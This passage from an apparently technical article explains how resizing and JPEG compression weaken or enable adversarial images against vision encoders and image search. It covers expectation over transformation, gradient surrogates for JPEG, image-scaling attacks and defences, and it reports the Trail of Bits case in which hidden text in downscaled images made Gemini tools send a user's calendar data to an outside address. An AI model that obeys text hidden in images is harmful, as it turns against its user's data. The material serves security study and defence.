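| Bilinear, Pillow | 64 | 1.3 |

Pillow's bicubic method uses more pixels than its bilinear method but leaves slightly more of the perturbation, because it gives more weight to the central pixels to keep the picture sharp. The amount left also depends on where the sampling point falls. If it falls exactly on a pixel, a bilinear kernel 2 pixels wide uses only that pixel, and the change stays at 8. So an attacker who knows only that a system "resizes to 224 with bilinear interpolation" could expect anywhere from 1.3 to 8 of the change to remain.

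Differences in default resizing methods also make the outcome for an adversarial image harder to predict. Quiring and colleagues found that bilinear was the standard choice in the machine-learning frameworks Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow, while Pillow used on its own defaulted to nearest neighbour. A programmer could therefore change the outcome just by calling Pillow directly.

Exact cancellation, as in the chessboard example, also happens in real software. Many resizers store their weights as whole numbers, so the main calculation is exact integer arithmetic. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) prove that every such downscaler turns some non-zero differences between images into exactly zero. They used this to build pairs of images that look different to a person and have different correct answers to the same question, yet reach a vision-language model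 as identical data. Their method could build such pairs for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations they examined.

Designing a pattern that cancels exactly requires knowing the weights precisely. When Cakiroglu and colleagues calculated 72 cancelling patterns with ordinary fractions and rounded them to whole pixel values, none cancelled completely, and about 1% of the output values still differed. An ordinary adversarial perturbation is therefore unlikely to vanish completely by chance. But any part of it that matches one of these patterns doesn't help the attacker, however visible it is in the file.

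### A thumbnail on the way to the encoder

A search pipeline often shrinks an image more than once. The shop's photograph from the first section starts at 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. If the platform uses plain averaging to make a copy 800 pixels wide, a random perturbation of plus or minus 8 falls to about 2.1. When the encoder's software then reduces that copy to 336 by 224, the perturbation falls to about 0.9.

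Starting from the 320-pixel copy gives almost the same final figure, because that copy has already gone through nearly all of the averaging. For this kind of perturbation, the larger thumbnail helps the attacker less than its size suggests. It helps more if the perturbation is smooth or the attacker designed it for that file.

Compression between the two reductions weakens the perturbation further. When the platform saves the 800-pixel copy, averaging has already reduced the random change from 8 to about 2.1 per pixel, and compression at quality 75 is likely to round away much of what is left. An experiment that compresses a picture without first shrinking it won't measure this effect.

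Enlarging the picture later does not restore the discarded differences, because the software creates the new pixels by interpolating between the ones that remain.

### What cropping and shifting remove

Cropping removes part of a perturbation and leaves the rest unchanged. CLIP's centre crop of the shop's picture keeps two thirds of the changed pixels if the perturbation is spread evenly over the image, but could remove all of them if it is concentrated near the left or right edge.

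Cropping an image before resizing it also affects the perturbation in the part that remains. Suppose a website crops the 800 by 533 copy to 720 by 480. The encoder's software still shrinks the shorter edge to 224 pixels, but the reduction ratio is now 2.14 instead of 2.38. Each new pixel therefore combines a different group of old ones, even in the middle of the picture, where the website changed nothing. Parts of the perturbation that would have added up without the crop may now cancel.

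Cropping an image without rescaling it can still shift the perturbation relative to the encoder's grid. CLIP's ViT-B/32, for instance, divides its input into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and processes each square as a unit, so a shift of a few pixels moves parts of the perturbation into neighbouring squares. An attack optimised for one exact position may then lose some of its effect, even though the pixel changes themselves are undamaged.

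Cropping also removes content that an ordinary search depends on, so its effect on clean pictures needs measuring. In *Fix Before Search*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this with a benchmark of imperfect query images. They altered 1,128 photographs in ten ways and used each version to search for the text passage that answered a question about the picture. Their main test used nomic-embed-text-v1.5, a model that places images and text in the same embedding space. None of the photographs was adversarial, and the benchmark did not test resizing on its own.

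| Change to the query image | Fall in R@5 |
|---|---|
| Rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 49% |
| Mirroring | 33.5% |
| Cropping to 40–70% of width and height | 19.1% |
| Random noise | 12.3% |
| Blurring | 5.2% |

The crops kept between 16% and 49% of the picture's area, so they were harsher than the centre crop in the shop's case, but they are still a useful baseline. If adversarial queries lose a fifth of their successes after a crop like this, clean photographs would have lost about as many, so the loss is little evidence of how fragile the perturbation is.

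Blurring reduced recall on clean queries by only 5.2%, and smoothing is the operation that damages fine perturbations most. A search engine might therefore weaken some attacks by blurring queries, with a modest loss of recall, though the benchmark did not test blurring as a defence.

The same researchers ran a small test with Google Lens, Google's visual search service. They gave a language model the titles of the pages that Lens found and asked it questions about the pictures. It answered 56% correctly with the original images, 52% with blurred ones, 44% with noisy ones and 40% with cropped ones. The test used only 25 images, so the difference between the original and blurred versions is one answer.

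### Adversarial queries at several sizes

The flower experiments of Tolias and colleagues, in which a harmless "carrier" picture stands in for a private target picture, show how much resizing can cost an adversarial image in an actual retrieval test. Because a search system might shrink the query to an unknown size, the researchers optimised the image for several sizes at once, by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \ell\,(x^{s}, x_t^{s}) + \lambda\,\lVert x - x_c \rVert^2$$

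Here $x$ is the adversarial image, $x_t$ the target and $x_c$ the carrier. The superscript $s$ marks a picture resized so that its longer side has $s$ pixels, and $S$ is the set of sizes the attacker prepares for. The function $\ell$ measures how much the network's response to the adversarial image differs from its response to the target. The last term penalises changes to the carrier, with weight $\lambda$. The method uses the idea behind expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a perturbation for its average effect over varied processing, but it varies only the image size.

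In a second version, the researchers blurred the image slightly before each resize during optimisation. The search system did not apply this blur. Blurring kept the optimiser from relying on very fine detail, which different resizers treat differently, and pushed the perturbation towards smoother changes. Larger reductions needed a stronger blur. Halving an image of 1,024 pixels, for example, called for a standard deviation of 0.6 pixels.

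In one set of tests, researchers attacked ResNet18, a convolutional network whose weights they knew. They used RParis, a benchmark of Paris landmarks with 70 queries, and scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant pictures appear nearer the top. The table gives the score for the intended query and for the adversarial image that replaced it, with the fall in brackets.

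| Longer side in the test | Intended query | Adversarial image, no blurring | Adversarial image, with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pixels | 46.9 | 45.0 (−1.9) | 45.1 (−1.8) |
| 768 pixels | 48.0 | 40.8 (−7.2) | 42.0 (−6.0) |
| 512 pixels | 49.7 | 29.0 (−20.7) | 37.8 (−11.9) |

The attacker wants the flower to retrieve the same pictures as the private photograph, so a smaller fall in score means a more successful attack. At the original size of 1,024 pixels, the flower was an almost perfect substitute. At 512 pixels, the version without blurring kept only 58% of the photograph's score, while the version with blurring kept 76%.

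Blurring helped at 512 pixels on all four of the study's benchmarks, most of all on Holidays, where it reduced the fall from 17.1 points to 4.9. Results at larger sizes were mixed. On ROxford, the Oxford counterpart of RParis, blurring increased the fall at 768 pixels from 3.7 points to 5.3, so it may not help an attacker who expects little shrinking.

In separate tests on AlexNet, an older network, optimising for several sizes worked clearly better than optimising for one. Without blurring, the attack was significantly less effective at sizes the attacker had not optimised for. Spacing the chosen sizes logarithmically helped at very small sizes but hurt at larger ones.

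Later processing can amplify a small error from resizing. Some retrieval systems apply "whitening", which recentres and rescales the finished embeddings. The attacker had left this step out of the optimisation. On AlexNet, with the image shrunk to 768 pixels, the adversarial image scored 0.8 points below the intended query without whitening and 5.1 points below with it. At the original size, the gap with whitening was only 0.2 points.

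These results may not carry over to invisible attacks, because Tolias and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, which removed any penalty for changing the carrier. In a comparable AlexNet attack, that setting produced a root-mean-square change of about 34 on the 0 to 255 scale, far above the usual budgets of 8 or 16. Raising $\lambda$ until the typical change was about 7 cut the cosine similarity between the adversarial image and the target from 0.990 to 0.767, even without resizing. A perturbation small enough to escape notice would therefore start with a weaker match to the target and could well lose more when the image shrinks.

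Not knowing the network hindered the attack much more than not knowing the image size. When the researchers optimised images on AlexNet and ResNet18 together and tested them on a third network, VGG16, the score on RParis fell by 47.4 points, from 54.0 to 6.6. All three networks are older than CLIP, so the exact losses may not apply to the encoders in current search systems. But resizing happens before any encoder receives the image, so it remains a difficulty for the attacker.

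### Images that change when they shrink

Resizing hinders the attacks discussed so far, but an image-scaling attack depends on it. The file looks harmless at full size, and downscaling turns it into a different picture. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described this attack on deep learning applications. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reported successful attacks on cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the services did not reveal how they resized images.

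This attack exploits the resizing step, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness in the encoder. The encoder may represent the small picture correctly, but it is not the picture a person saw. The attacker therefore needs to know only the resizing method and the final size, not the model.

Sparse sampling makes the attack possible. With nearest-neighbour resizing and a fourfold reduction, one pixel in sixteen determines the whole small image, and the software ignores the rest. A bilinear kernel 2 pixels wide uses at most a quarter of the pixels at the same ratio, and at most a sixteenth in an eightfold reduction. Quiring and colleagues put the upper limit on the share of pixels used at

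$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel's width and $\beta$ the reduction ratio, horizontally and vertically. When that share is small, the few pixels that count are scattered thinly enough for a viewer to overlook them. The attacker can reduce the share further by supplying a larger file.

When resizing averages all the pixels in a block, an attacker can no longer control the result by changing only a few of them. In a 4 by 4 block, changing one pixel from black to white moves the average by only about 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. To turn a dark block into a bright one, the attacker has to alter most of its pixels, which makes the hidden picture visible at full size.

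Quiring and colleagues tested this with 600 source images, each paired with a hidden image of a different kind. After downscaling, a classifier recognised the hidden subject in nearly every case, whichever library did the resizing. The researchers also showed some of the files to 36 people, who missed most of the hidden images built for OpenCV and TensorFlow once the reduction was more than fivefold. They always spotted the hidden subject in files built for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

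The researchers then designed attacks specifically against area averaging. These always produced the intended small image, but they changed so much of the original that the manipulation was never hidden. One version had to change around half of the pixels in most cases. Choosing an original that already resembled the hidden picture did not solve the problem.

Area averaging is slower than copying single pixels, can blur useful detail, and leaves faint traces of the manipulated pixels that sometimes still cause a wrong classification. As an alternative, the researchers proposed replacing each vulnerable pixel with the median of its surroundings before resizing. This restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of the attack images. Another option is to detect the attacks. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*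 that they could reliably detect attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

No resizing method guarantees that the small picture is faithful to the large one. Area averaging makes it hard to hide content that appears only after shrinking, but Cakiroglu and colleagues found that it can still make visible content disappear, at least at the whole-number ratios they tested.

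When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the work on defences, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said that nobody had reported a real attack. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrated successful attacks on the Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. These products shrank large images before passing them to a model, and text that users could not see at full size became readable in the small version. The model could then treat that text as an instruction. In one demonstration, the command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to an outside email address, helped by a default setting that let connected tools act without confirmation.

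Trail of Bits advised developers to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them. It did not recommend relying on a safer resizing method, because other methods may also be vulnerable. Where shrinking is unavoidable, it advised showing users the exact image the model receives. The firm considered the strongest protection to be a rule that text in an image cannot trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

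The degree of shrinking also matters for hidden text. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* that attack success averaged 58.75% when images shrank from 512 pixels to 64, but only 6.85% at 224 pixels, a common input size for encoders.

In image search, an attacker would probably want the system to store the embedding of one picture while people see another. If the search engine uses the same sparse sampling for thumbnails as for encoder inputs, and at a similar size, the hidden picture may appear on the results page, which could expose the attack. If it uses sparse sampling for the encoder but makes thumbnails by averaging, searchers would see the harmless picture, ranked according to the hidden one.

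## How do attackers optimise an image to survive processing?

An attacker who expects an image to be compressed and resized can simulate both steps while computing the perturbation. The optimiser then favours pixel changes that still mislead the model after processing, even if other changes would work better on the unprocessed file. This can make an adversarial image much more likely to work after real processing, provided the simulation is close enough.

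### Averaging over possible processing

An ordinary attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\bigl(f(x+\delta)\bigr) \quad\text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $f$ is the model, and $J$ is a score that rises as the attacker gets closer to the goal. In an attack on image search, $f$ would be the image encoder and $J$ could be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and a chosen query. The attacker improves δ in small steps by following the gradient, which has one number for each pixel value, giving how fast $J$ would rise if that value increased slightly.

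Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single score with an average:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Bigl[J\bigl(f(t(x+\delta))\bigr)\Bigr] \quad\text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The symbol $t$ stands for one possible way of processing the image, and $T$ for all the possible ways, with their probabilities. The attacker chooses $T$, which for the shop's photograph might include shrinking it to several widths, shifting the crop by a few pixels, and compressing it as a JPEG at qualities from 50 to 95.

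No computer can try every combination, so the attacker estimates the average from samples. Each step of the optimisation works as follows.

1. Draw a few random transformations from $T$.
2. Apply each one to the current adversarial image.
3. Run the model on each result and trace the gradient back through the transformation to the pixels of the file.
4. Average the gradients and move the pixels in that direction.
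5. Trim any change that exceeds the budget.

Each step uses new random transformations, so the errors from unrepresentative batches tend to cancel over hundreds of steps. The same procedure works for an adversarial hub if $J$ is the average similarity to many queries.

### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels and the attacker may change each by at most 1. The model's score for a change is 6 times the change in the first pixel minus the change in the second. In the raw file, the best change is therefore to raise the first pixel by 1 and lower the second by 1, which scores 6 + 1 = 7.

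Now suppose that processing replaces both pixels with their average. The two changes cancel and the score falls to 0. After averaging, the score depends only on the sum of the two changes, and raising either pixel by 1 adds 2.5 to it.

If the attacker expects processing half the time, the average gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6,\,-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2.5,\;2.5) = (4.25,\;0.75)$$

Both numbers are positive, so the attacker raises both pixels.

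| Change | Score in the raw file | Score after processing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The durable change is weaker in the raw file, where it scores 5 instead of 7. If the model makes a mistake only at a score of 6 or more, the durable change fails with or without processing until the attacker raises the budget to 1.2. The attacker also has to compute two gradients at each step instead of one.

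The result depends on how likely the attacker thinks processing is. If the attacker assumes a 20% chance, the second entry of the average gradient becomes −0.3, and the optimiser returns to the fragile change (1, −1). The optimiser chooses the fragile change whenever the assumed probability is below about 29%.

### The first tests of EOT

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018, first circulated in 2017). They wanted adversarial images that would still work after being printed and photographed. They attacked Inception v3, whose weights they knew, using 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they chose a random wrong label and optimised the image to receive that label under random scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise.

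They then tested each finished image under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time. When they applied the same transformations to the unaltered originals, the classifier gave the chosen label 0.01% of the time and the correct label 70.0% of the time, so the transformations alone explain almost none of the attack's success.

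This is strong evidence that the method works when the attacker knows the range of processing, because the test transformations came from the same range as those used in the optimisation. It is weaker evidence that the images would survive processing on the web. The smallest scaling factor was 0.9, whereas a thumbnail may be a quarter of the original width, and the transformations did not include JPEG compression. The researchers also penalised visible colour differences rather than setting a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, and some of the perturbations were noticeable.

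"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested whether an attack can work without exact knowledge of how an image will be altered. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with surface patterns meant to make a classifier label them a rifle and an espresso. They could not model the printer, lighting or camera exactly, so they optimised the patterns to work across wide ranges of colour error, brightness and noise. In 100 photographs of each object, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and the baseball an espresso 59 times. An attacker with only a rough idea of a search engine's pipeline could use the same approach.

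Many of the failures were near misses. When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, the most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster". A near miss may still help an attacker in search, where a planted picture ranks higher with each increase in similarity.

Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and that EOT offers no guarantee outside the chosen range. EOT also takes more computation. For the solid objects, they averaged over 40 views at each step, which required about 40 runs of the model instead of one. They reused up to 80% of the views from the previous step because rendering new ones took a lot of computation. The extra computation is probably a minor obstacle to planting an image, since the attacker only has to do it once, before uploading.

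### Getting a gradient through JPEG

Shrinking, cropping and colour averaging all compute new pixel values as weighted sums of old ones, so gradients pass through them, but JPEG's rounding step blocks them. If a coefficient divided by its step size is 0.8, it rounds to 1. At 0.81 it still rounds to 1, so a small change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. A zero gradient gives the optimiser no direction in which to move the pixels, even though a larger move might help.

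In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced rounding with a smooth formula during the optimisation:

$$\text{round}(x) + \bigl(x - \text{round}(x)\bigr)^3$$

The added term is never larger than 0.125, so the result stays close to real rounding, but it now has a slope.

| Coefficient divided by step | Real rounding | Shin and Song's formula | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
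| 0.4 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.12 |

The formula's slope is steepest halfway between whole numbers, where a small change can alter the rounded value, and almost flat near whole numbers. If a photograph is already a JPEG with the same quantisation steps and block alignment, its values start near whole numbers, so the formula gives the attacker little guidance at first.

This formula is a differentiable surrogate, meaning a smooth replacement for a step that blocks gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) also used Shin and Song's smooth alternative in tests with a pool of 33 kinds of image transformation.

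Attackers can also keep real JPEG and simplify only the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this "straight-through" method. The attacker compresses the image with ordinary software, runs the model on the result, and then computes the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. If $g$ is compression and $\hat{x}$ is the current image, the approximation is

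$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This approximation is reasonable because a compressed picture looks much like the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors are small enough for the optimisation to succeed.

The straight-through method also pushes coefficients that are far from a rounding boundary. A coefficient at 0.1 rounds to 0 and has no effect on the compressed image, but the attacker can keep moving it until it passes 0.5 and rounds to 1. Some of this effort is wasted because the budget may run out before the coefficient reaches the boundary.

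Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the more general technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It uses the real processing step on the image and any suitable surrogate to compute the gradient. Against two defences not based on JPEG, they found that using the surrogate for both made the attack far weaker or useless. Shin and Song used their surrogate for both, but their images still worked on real JPEG, presumably because their formula closely approximates rounding.

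An attacker who can alter the picture after compression doesn't need these techniques. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) studies that case, in which the perturbation goes straight from the attacker to the model. Someone who plants a picture on the web normally can't alter it at that stage.

### Preparing for one quality or several

Shin and Song tested their method on ResNet-50, whose weights they knew, with 1,000 ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. In one set of attacks, they tried to make the model give each image a particular wrong label out of 1,000, with a budget of 7. They optimised some images for no compression, some for JPEG quality 25 alone, and some for no compression and qualities 75, 50 and 25 together. They then compressed the images with ordinary JPEG software. The table shows the attack success rate.

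| Optimised for | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four conditions | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Shin and Song report in their abstract a success rate "up to 691×" greater than the ordinary attack's. This figure is 69.1% divided by 0.1%, the two attacks' success rates at quality 25. The test used 1,000 images, so 0.1% is one image, and a second success for the ordinary attack would have cut the ratio to about 346. At quality 75, which is closer to what people use for photographs on the web, the ratio is about 9. That is still a large gain, from roughly one image in ten to nine in ten.

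The combined attack reduced success in the raw file only slightly, from 99.2% to 97.2%. The perturbation's overall size grew by 13%, although no pixel value changed by more than the budget allowed. The loss of success was greater in attacks that had a budget of 1 and aimed for any wrong label. Without compression, optimising for all four conditions raised the classifier's accuracy from 1.6% to 9.1%, so the attack failed more often. At quality 25, it lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 27.9%, compared with 60.2% for clean images compressed in the same way. An attacker with a small budget therefore loses more success in the raw file and gains less durability.

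In the attacks that aimed for any wrong label, Shin and Song gave more weight at each step to those of the four conditions under which the attack was doing worst, so that success at one quality could not make up for failure at another. They tested the images only at the qualities they had used in the optimisation, without resizing or a second compression, so the results do not show how well the images would work at, for example, quality 60 after a platform had halved their width.

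*TAFIM* (2021), a study of perturbations that protect photographs of faces from manipulation, also found that training for one fixed compression quality limited performance at others. It instead drew a new quality at random, from 1 to 99, at every training step. This covers the whole scale, but an attacker who expects ordinary web images would waste effort on the lowest settings.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong quality

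Preparing an image for one JPEG quality can be worse than not preparing it for compression at all. *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, 2025) compares the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that still works, with a version that simulates one fixed JPEG quality and a version that searches for the right quality for each image. The attacker knew the model's weights. The table shows success after compression and the study's measure of average distortion.

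| Version of the attack | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG in the optimisation | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 0.067 |
| One fixed quality | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% | 0.068 |
| Quality found by search | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 0.121 |

The fixed version evidently suited JPEG quality 80. At quality 90, which compresses the image less, it succeeded half as often as the attack that ignored JPEG.

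The rounding steps may explain this. One of the low-frequency coefficients has a step of 6 at quality 70, 4 at quality 80 and 2 at quality 90. Suppose the attacker moves it from 0 to 2.1. At quality 80, rounding raises it to 4, which almost doubles the change, so the optimiser doesn't need to increase it further. At quality 90, the coefficient is rounded to 2, which may be too little to fool the model. At quality 70, it returns to 0. An attack that looks for the smallest workable perturbation leaves little margin for these losses.

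In Shin and Song's experiments, success fell less when compression was lighter than the attack was optimised for. With a budget of 9, images optimised only for quality 75 succeeded 94.6% of the time at that quality and 72.3% with no compression, but only 6.0% at quality 50 and 0.7% at quality 25. Their attack did not try to minimise the perturbation, so it probably left more margin for a mismatch.

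Searching for the right quality restored success to about 65% at all three settings in the 2025 study, but average distortion rose by 77% compared with the fixed version. The method also needs one query to the target system per image. For a planted picture, one query could mean uploading it and waiting a long time for indexing. An attacker can learn the platform's compression settings faster by uploading a test picture and downloading it again, because a JPEG file contains its own table of step sizes, but the file does not show what a search engine does to the picture later.

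An attacker who can't find out the processing settings can train for a range of them. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2026) trains a generative network under varying scaling and compression settings, then adds a stage designed to improve transfer to other models. In tests on ImageNet, the attack's average success rate after preprocessing reached 96.3% against models built to resist attack. Any wrong answer counts as a success here, and causing one is much easier than moving a picture toward a chosen search query.

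### Can processing serve as a defence?

In 2018, several research groups proposed deliberately processing images to remove perturbations. Guo and colleagues tested five methods: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. With the strongest method, a classifier stayed more than 60% accurate under attack. Xie and colleagues enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position on a blank background. The strongest attack they tested covered a small fixed set of sizes and positions and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They called attacking many more combinations "computationally impossible".

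Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke both defences. They used EOT against cropping and random enlargement, straight-through gradients against JPEG and colour reduction, and both techniques against the two methods that were random and also blocked gradients. Against the strongest of the five methods, accuracy fell to 0% and every attacked image received the label the attacker had chosen, with a typical pixel change of about 13. Accuracy also fell to 0% against random enlargement, with a budget of about 8. They counted an attack on random enlargement as successful only if it worked in all ten random trials.

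These attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker designed them with full knowledge of the defence. The defences had made the gradient hard to compute without making the model harder to fool, an effect Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call "obfuscated gradients". They found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, and defeated six of those completely. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) proposes another defence and notes that straight-through gradients had defeated several earlier ones.

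In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) tried to make JPEG compression unpredictable. Their system compresses each 8-by-8-pixel block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. It then takes a vote among several classifiers, each retrained on images compressed at one of those qualities. They reported that their methods eliminated up to 98% of attacks by someone who knew the original classifier but not the defence, and up to 94% of attacks by someone who did not know the model.

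A year later, *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) tested the system against attackers who knew about the defence. Several of SHIELD's designers worked on the study. The attack compressed the whole image at each of the four qualities with Shin and Song's surrogate and averaged the results over all four classifiers, instead of trying to predict which block would get which quality. The budget was 16, and the goal was to make the system choose the label it ranked least likely.

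| What the attacker knows, besides the type of network | Chosen label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and the defence | 64.3% | 1.7% |
| The defence only | 0% | 21.4% |
| Neither | 0% | 38.1% |
| No attack | | 63.3% |

Losing access to the weights hurt this attacker more than not knowing the compression. Without the weights, the attacker had to train substitute classifiers, whose images caused many errors but never the intended one. A planted image usually needs to match particular queries, which is closer to the targeted goal in the middle column. An attacker might have the right weights if a search system uses an open encoder such as CLIP, but not if the operator trained its own.

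Cornelius and colleagues' adversarial images at first failed against the public version of SHIELD, although they worked against another implementation with the same compression and weights. The public version was accidentally still cropping the centre of each image, a step intended only for training, and the images had been optimised without accounting for it. The images worked once the researchers switched the crop off. Further experiments showed that the crop had contributed significantly to the robustness reported in 2018.

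This episode shows how much an ordinary processing step can matter when the attacker doesn't know about it. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already defeated random cropping by including it in the optimisation, so cropping is not a reliable defence. A search engine's undocumented crops and resizes probably also protect it only until an attacker learns what they are or optimises for a wide enough range of them.

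### Compression that invents detail

More recent proposals replace JPEG with learned codecs, which are neural networks trained to compress and rebuild images. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* compared two of them, ELIC and HiFiC, with JPEG at quality 25. The attacker always knew the classifier's weights and used an iterative attack with a budget of 8. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy when the attacker ignored the codec and when the optimisation included it. ViT is a vision transformer, a type of network many versions of CLIP use.

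| Codec | ResNet50, codec ignored | ResNet50, codec included | ViT, codec ignored | ViT, codec included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | | 1% | |
| JPEG | 98% | 21% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 98% | 28% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

All three codecs appear to be excellent defences only when the attacker doesn't take them into account. When the attacker did, the transformer's accuracy with JPEG and HiFiC was below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing, even though the images came from only ten easily recognised categories.

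Repeating the compression several times made the defence stronger, even though the attacker modelled every round. A picture on the web may well go through more than one codec, and an attacker might do worse there than in the experiment, where the rounds were identical and the attacker knew how many there would be.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, later tested more codecs with stronger attacks, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They wanted to know whether a codec that produces realistic pictures helps defend against attacks. A realistic codec discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves, for example, and fills in new leaf-like texture when it rebuilds the picture. The invented detail may cover what is left of the perturbation.

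The attackers tried computing gradients directly through the codec, using straight-through gradients, and training a separate network to imitate the codec and supply the gradients. Other researchers have trained similar networks to imitate a whole social platform. The attackers also tried to make the codec distort the picture so badly that the classifier would fail. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy under the most effective attack, with a budget of 8. MRIC and CRDR are codecs with adjustable realism, and HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior.

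| Codec | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.24% | |
| ELIC | 4.98% | |
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| CRDR | 8.60% | 21.18% |
| MRIC | 12.20% | 21.10% |

Realism clearly made the attacks harder, and Räber and colleagues argue that this protection is genuine rather than a result of blocked gradients. But even with the best codecs, the classifier was wrong on nearly four images in five, and its accuracy was below 8% at a budget of 16. The attacks normally ran for only 10 steps, whereas Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used between 100 and 10,000, so a longer attack might lower accuracy further. The attacks also aimed for any wrong label, so the experiment does not show how often an attacker could force a particular one.

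A search operator could add a learned codec to its pipeline with a moderate increase in computing time. On one graphics card, *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* measured 5 milliseconds per image for the classifier alone, 8 with JPEG and 14 with either of the learned codecs, ELIC or HiFiC. At that rate, a learned codec would add about 104 days of work on a single card for every billion images. The codec would also partly invent the fine texture of the images it rebuilds, so indexing them could harm searches that depend on such detail, such as a search for a particular fabric.

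## How much of an attack survives upload to a real platform?

An attacker can copy a published codec exactly, but social platforms don't publish their processing settings. The direct test is to upload adversarial images, download the platform's copies and run the model on those. Liu, Zhou and colleagues did this with Facebook and two Chinese services, WeChat and QQ, in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023). On ImageNet photographs, between 12% and 94.5% of their attacks worked on the copies downloaded from Facebook, depending mostly on how they had made the adversarial images.

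### What the platforms do to a picture

Drawing on earlier studies, Liu and colleagues describe Facebook's processing as four steps. Facebook decodes the upload into pixels and clips any value outside the range 0 to 255. It shrinks the picture if it exceeds 2,048 pixels. It then applies a filter meant to improve the picture's appearance, which researchers have not fully worked out. Finally, it saves a JPEG at a quality factor it chooses for each picture.

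To find the quality factors, the researchers uploaded 3,000 adversarial images of 256 by 256 pixels in a lossless format and read the step sizes from the JPEG files the platforms returned. They assigned each platform its most common value, which was 92 for Facebook (used for most of the images), 85 for QQ and 58 for WeChat. In the standard luminance table, the step for the highest-frequency pattern is 16 at quality 92, 30 at 85 and 83 at 58, so WeChat rounds fine detail about five times as coarsely as Facebook.

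Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) report a larger and more recent set of measurements in *TrueFake*, a study of detectors for synthetic images. They shared 60,000 pictures on each of three platforms through its programming interface. The last column of the table applies the platforms' resizing rules to the shop's 3,000 by 2,000 pixel photograph.

| Platform | JPEG quality | Shrinks pictures that are | The shop's photograph becomes |
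|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 61 to 92 | wider than 720 pixels | 720 by 480 |
| X | 87 | wider than 1,200 pixels | 1,200 by 800 |
| Telegram | 85 | taller than 800 pixels | 1,200 by 800 |

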